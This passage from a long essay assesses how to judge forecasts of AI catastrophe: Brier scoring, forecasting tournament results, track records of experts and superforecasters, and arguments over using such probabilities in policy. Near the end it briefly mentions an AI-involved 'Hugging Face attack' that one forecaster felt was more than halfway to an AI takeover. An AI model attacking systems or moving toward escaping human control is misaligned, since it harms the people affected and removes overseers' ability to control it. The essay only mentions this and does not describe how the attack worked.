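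Selection is a bigger problem than dishonesty. People who resign and warn the public are among the most worried, while employees who saw unreleased models and weren't alarmed rarely get much attention for saying so. Selection could also explain the pattern Marks described. Senior staff may be more concerned because they see more, or because people who joined Anthropic early did so out of concern about AI. Anthropic could test these explanations by recording employees' risk estimates when they join and again after they have seen the internal results.

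Coxon's own account suggests that inside access doesn't settle the matter. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understand them well. Both companies train some of the most capable models, so their staff presumably see similar kinds of evidence. If that evidence were decisive, the two groups should hold similar views, and OpenAI's staff have had the larger incident to learn from. This is one man's impression, and he formed some of it before July. But it fits the adversarial collaboration, in which people who had read the same material for eight weeks still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred.

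## Track records of experts, superforecasters and the public

Access to AI companies doesn't settle the disagreement, so outsiders need another way to decide whose judgement to trust, such as checking how accurate people's earlier forecasts were. Researchers have scored several sets of forecasts about AI, but the questions covered topics such as test results and company revenues over a few years, not extinction.

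### How to score a probability

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The most common grade for such forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. The superforecasters' 2.3% therefore scores

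(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

and the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84. Both scores are poor, since someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The average over many questions is more informative, and forecasters can't expect to improve it by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Someone who thinks an event is 30% likely and reports 30% expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 50% would worsen that to 0.25, and reporting 0% would worsen it to 0.30.

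A low average requires both calibration and resolution, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists as the two components of the score. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. They have good resolution if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

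The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, the ones in dispute. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. If it does happen, they score 0.98 and 0.998. Other scoring rules penalise the lower forecast much more heavily when the event happens, but when a single rare event doesn't happen, that is little evidence for one forecast over the other, whichever rule is used.

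### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance.

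Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In a class of 100, that is roughly the gap between the middle student and the third from the bottom. This is good evidence that experts and superforecasters can beat laypeople at forecasting subjects related to catastrophic risk, at least over three years. Some of the gap may come from effort, since the participants worked in teams for months and could read one another's reasons.

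Individual participants failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule, and the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

Both rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would have given the Olympiad gold medal no chance. It can never predict a catastrophe either, so its good score is no reason to expect that there won't be one.

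AI was the subject that surprised participants most. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

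On average, the experts gave these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. This favours the experts, but the sample is small and the four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all of them.

A forecasting experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 seems to support the same conclusion. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the actual results fell in the far tail of their forecasts. Steinhardt ranked the experts above the superforecasters, and put himself and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus above both. But he took the experts' and superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 tournament, so his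 ranking of those two groups isn't independent confirmation.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better performance on AI may therefore simply reflect enthusiasm for their own subject. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

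### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. If the most accurate participants had all given high estimates of extinction risk, or all low ones, outsiders would have had some reason to follow them.

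Forecasting skill may still matter for predicting extinction. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who scores highest, which would hide a modest correlation. The participants were also a select group, so the comparison was between good forecasters and slightly better ones. But the results don't support dismissing either side as bad at forecasting.

The superforecasters' errors about AI are a more specific reason to doubt their low risk estimates. This reason applies most to sceptics who thought AI would remain weak. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century, so they have learned only that it may arrive sooner.

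### Newer forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts by people who are very worried about AI have also been scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest, which ran it. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

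| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
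| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the results don't fit the idea that worried people always exaggerate what AI can do. The forecasters overestimated only one of the five benchmark scores, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Some of them had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores while the survey was still open, including FrontierMath's from 2% to about 24%.

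Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, close to the 80% target, but for revenue only 58% did. The forecasters were therefore better at predicting test scores than AI's effects on the world, which are mostly what forecasts of catastrophe are about.

The survey can't show who is right about the longer term either. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than people who expected it later, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39).

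The LEAP panel's record is still short, but it already includes some results. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, the level the median expert had expected by the end of 2030. But a reader of the report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems. At the time of the survey, the four best systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

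In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at 80% reliability would be at the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a system with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for December, and more than seven months remained in which another system could exceed the other two.

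Superforecasters have been changing their views on AI faster than experts or the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the average forecast rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047, three years before the median expert. Superforecasters' earlier errors about AI progress therefore count less against their current forecasts than against those from 2022.

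### What older studies found about expertise

The near-tie between experts and superforecasters in 2022 resembles what Philip Tetlock found earlier about political experts. For about two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they were only slightly more accurate than chance and less accurate than simple extrapolation. Specialists did no better in their own field than other well-informed people. Tetlock's experts beat a group of undergraduates, just as the tournament's participants later beat the public.

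Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds consistently forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This gives some reason to doubt any grand argument about AI, whether it concludes that superintelligence will certainly kill us or that technology always turns out fine.

His later work was more encouraging. From 2011, he and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers for a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They put the most accurate 2% in teams. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), these superforecasters easily won, even against intelligence analysts, and their way of thinking mattered more than expertise. The win over the analysts is hard to interpret, because it isn't clear that those who made forecasts were experts on the questions.

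The superforecasters' advantage over regular forecasters is better established. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports an error score of 0.146 for their combined forecasts, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for regular forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

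That is an impressive gain, but a 300-day horizon is far shorter than one that runs to 2100. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* adds that tournament questions are unusually clear, because their writers take care to make them measurable. Nobody has written a question as clear about whether humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

The one well-known comparison of experts' and non-experts' predictions about AI is unreliable. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and that more than a third of all predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that they had mistaken a column recording how each person reached the prediction for one recording whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and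 Sotala agreed with her, so the comparison isn't evidence for or against AI experts.

### Why long-run forecasts resist scoring

The concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a median of 20%, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. If the risk behind the 20% is the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe in the first three of those 77 years is

1 − 0.8^(3/77) ≈ 0.9%

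For the sceptics, the same calculation gives about 0.005%. Both groups expected no catastrophe in the first three years, and none occurred.

If an outsider in 2023 thought the two groups' forecasts were equally likely to be right, three years without a catastrophe should lower the outsider's estimate that the concerned group is right from 50% to 49.8%. Survival to 2100 would lower it only to about 44%, because the concerned group also thought survival was much more likely than not.

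Concerned forecasters don't assume a constant rate. They expect most of the danger to come once AI is far more capable than it is now, so three quiet years are even weaker evidence against them. This follows from what they believe, but it also means they can go a long time without being proved wrong. Their forecasts would be easier to test if they said in advance what they expect to see before the danger rises, and what would convince them that it won't.

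Near-term forecasts are easier to test. In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. An outsider might start by giving his figure and one near zero equal chances of being right. After a year without a takeover, the outsider should lower the chance that Christiano's figure is right from 50% to 47%. If Christiano repeated the 10% forecast every year, five years without a takeover would lower that chance to 37%, a real loss of credibility but not a refutation.

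Researchers could also pool many different rare events. If one forecaster gave each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gave each a 0.1% chance, and none happened, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by about 2.5 to 1. Pooling would take far more questions than the tournament has scored so far, and the result would apply to AI only if people misjudge different disasters in similar ways.

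Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Researchers can score short-run questions properly, but it's debatable how relevant those questions are to extinction. They suggest choosing groups of early-warning signs that forecasters can predict over a few years, each connected to the long-run danger in a different way. They also expect the most useful participants to be people who quickly revise short-range forecasts, rather than visionaries who see far ahead. But predicting warning signs well helps only if those signs do come before a catastrophe.

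The tournament's next questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, the experts will again have been less wrong about the speed of progress. The answer won't show whether people can keep such systems under control, which is the two sides' main disagreement.

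### Whether governments should use the forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on these forecasts. They think the numbers mislead people because most probabilities people see come from a tested method, so they tend to trust a risk with a number more than one without. They say someone can give odds on a horse race without explaining them, but a government that restricts people owes them an explanation. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

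They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also claim that the restrictive policies they oppose are likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would increase it. He added that governments should also check that their policies do more good than harm if the risk is high.

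Englander is right about this. Claiming that a policy would increase existential risk is a forecast too, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no better reference class or model for it than anyone else. They can still put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, but someone could accept that rule and still estimate existential risk at 20%.

People who defend the use of probabilities also point out that governments will act on somebody's expectations anyway, and that expectations are harder to check when they are expressed in words. In January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", while some commentators still predicted that it wouldn't happen. The Metaculus community's forecast of an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could learn more from the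 rising forecast than from Biden's phrase, and could later judge how accurate it had been.

The example shows that probabilities can be useful on a question that events settle within weeks. They are less useful for AI catastrophe because Metaculus has no comparable record there. The defenders' case is stronger when they ask for forecasts of the steps before a catastrophe, since a government can watch for those steps and decide in advance how to respond.

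Stating forecasts as numbers can also reveal contradictions that words would hide. Suppose an official puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but also sees a 1% chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if one happened. These figures are inconsistent whatever the true risk is, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the official's stated total.

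Even a perfectly accurate p(doom), or forecast of the total risk, is not enough to choose a policy. Malcolm Sharpe, another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, observed that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. A measure that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5% does more good than one that cuts it from 10% to 9.8%. Most published forecasts give only the total risk.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

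In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence about the experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thought they might notice which expert answers the other's objections. This helps only a little with AI, because neither side of the adversarial collaboration was clearly unable to answer the other's objections, and a fluent speaker can do well with a bad argument. The Harvard audience grew more worried after one evening with Nate Soares, but that doesn't show his argument was sound.

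The number of experts who agree is also a limited guide to whether they are right. Goldman pointed out that if followers would believe a guru's opinion whether or not it was true, their agreement adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion. A layperson should therefore give more weight to agreement between people with different training and different friends. By this test, concern among machine-learning researchers who have no connection with AI safety counts for more than concern among people who came to AI through the effective altruism movement.

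Credentials are useful to a layperson who considers what skill each one demonstrates. Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands machine learning, and the title of superforecaster is good evidence that someone can predict geopolitical events about a year ahead. No one has a qualification in forecasting extinction, because none exists. People at AI companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risk, so a layperson can rarely tell from a forecaster's employer whether to adjust the forecast up or down for bias.

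Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens when predicted. For AI, a useful record consists of predictions published in advance, each with a date and a probability, on enough questions that luck can't explain the result. The record should include the failures, and a layperson should ask whether extending the trend would have done as well.

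Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, came third of the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, according to Epoch AI. That record is a good reason to listen to her on what AI systems will be able to do next year, but a much weaker reason to accept her feeling that the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover, because nobody has ever scored a forecast of that kind. Even near-term behaviour can surprise her, and she said afterwards that the attack had done so in several ways.

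A layperson can now also ask an AI for a forecast. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a regular forecasting competition, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, though the margin was not statistically significant. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers don't yet know how well this success carries over to other kinds of question. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An AI's estimate of the chance of extinction therefore has the same weakness as a superforecaster's, because success in forecasting competitions may not carry over to that question.

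A layperson who can't tell from these checks which group to trust can average their forecasts. Weighting the concerned and sceptical groups' medians of 20% and 0.12% equally gives about 10%. Giving the concerned group only 5% of the weight gives 1.1%, still nine times the sceptics' figure. To stay close to 0.12%, a layperson has to be nearly sure that the concerned group deserves no weight. But the weight a group gets should depend on how it does on checks like Goldman's. The domain experts deserve some because they have been less wrong about AI progress, and the superforecasters deserve some because they have been accurate on many other subjects.
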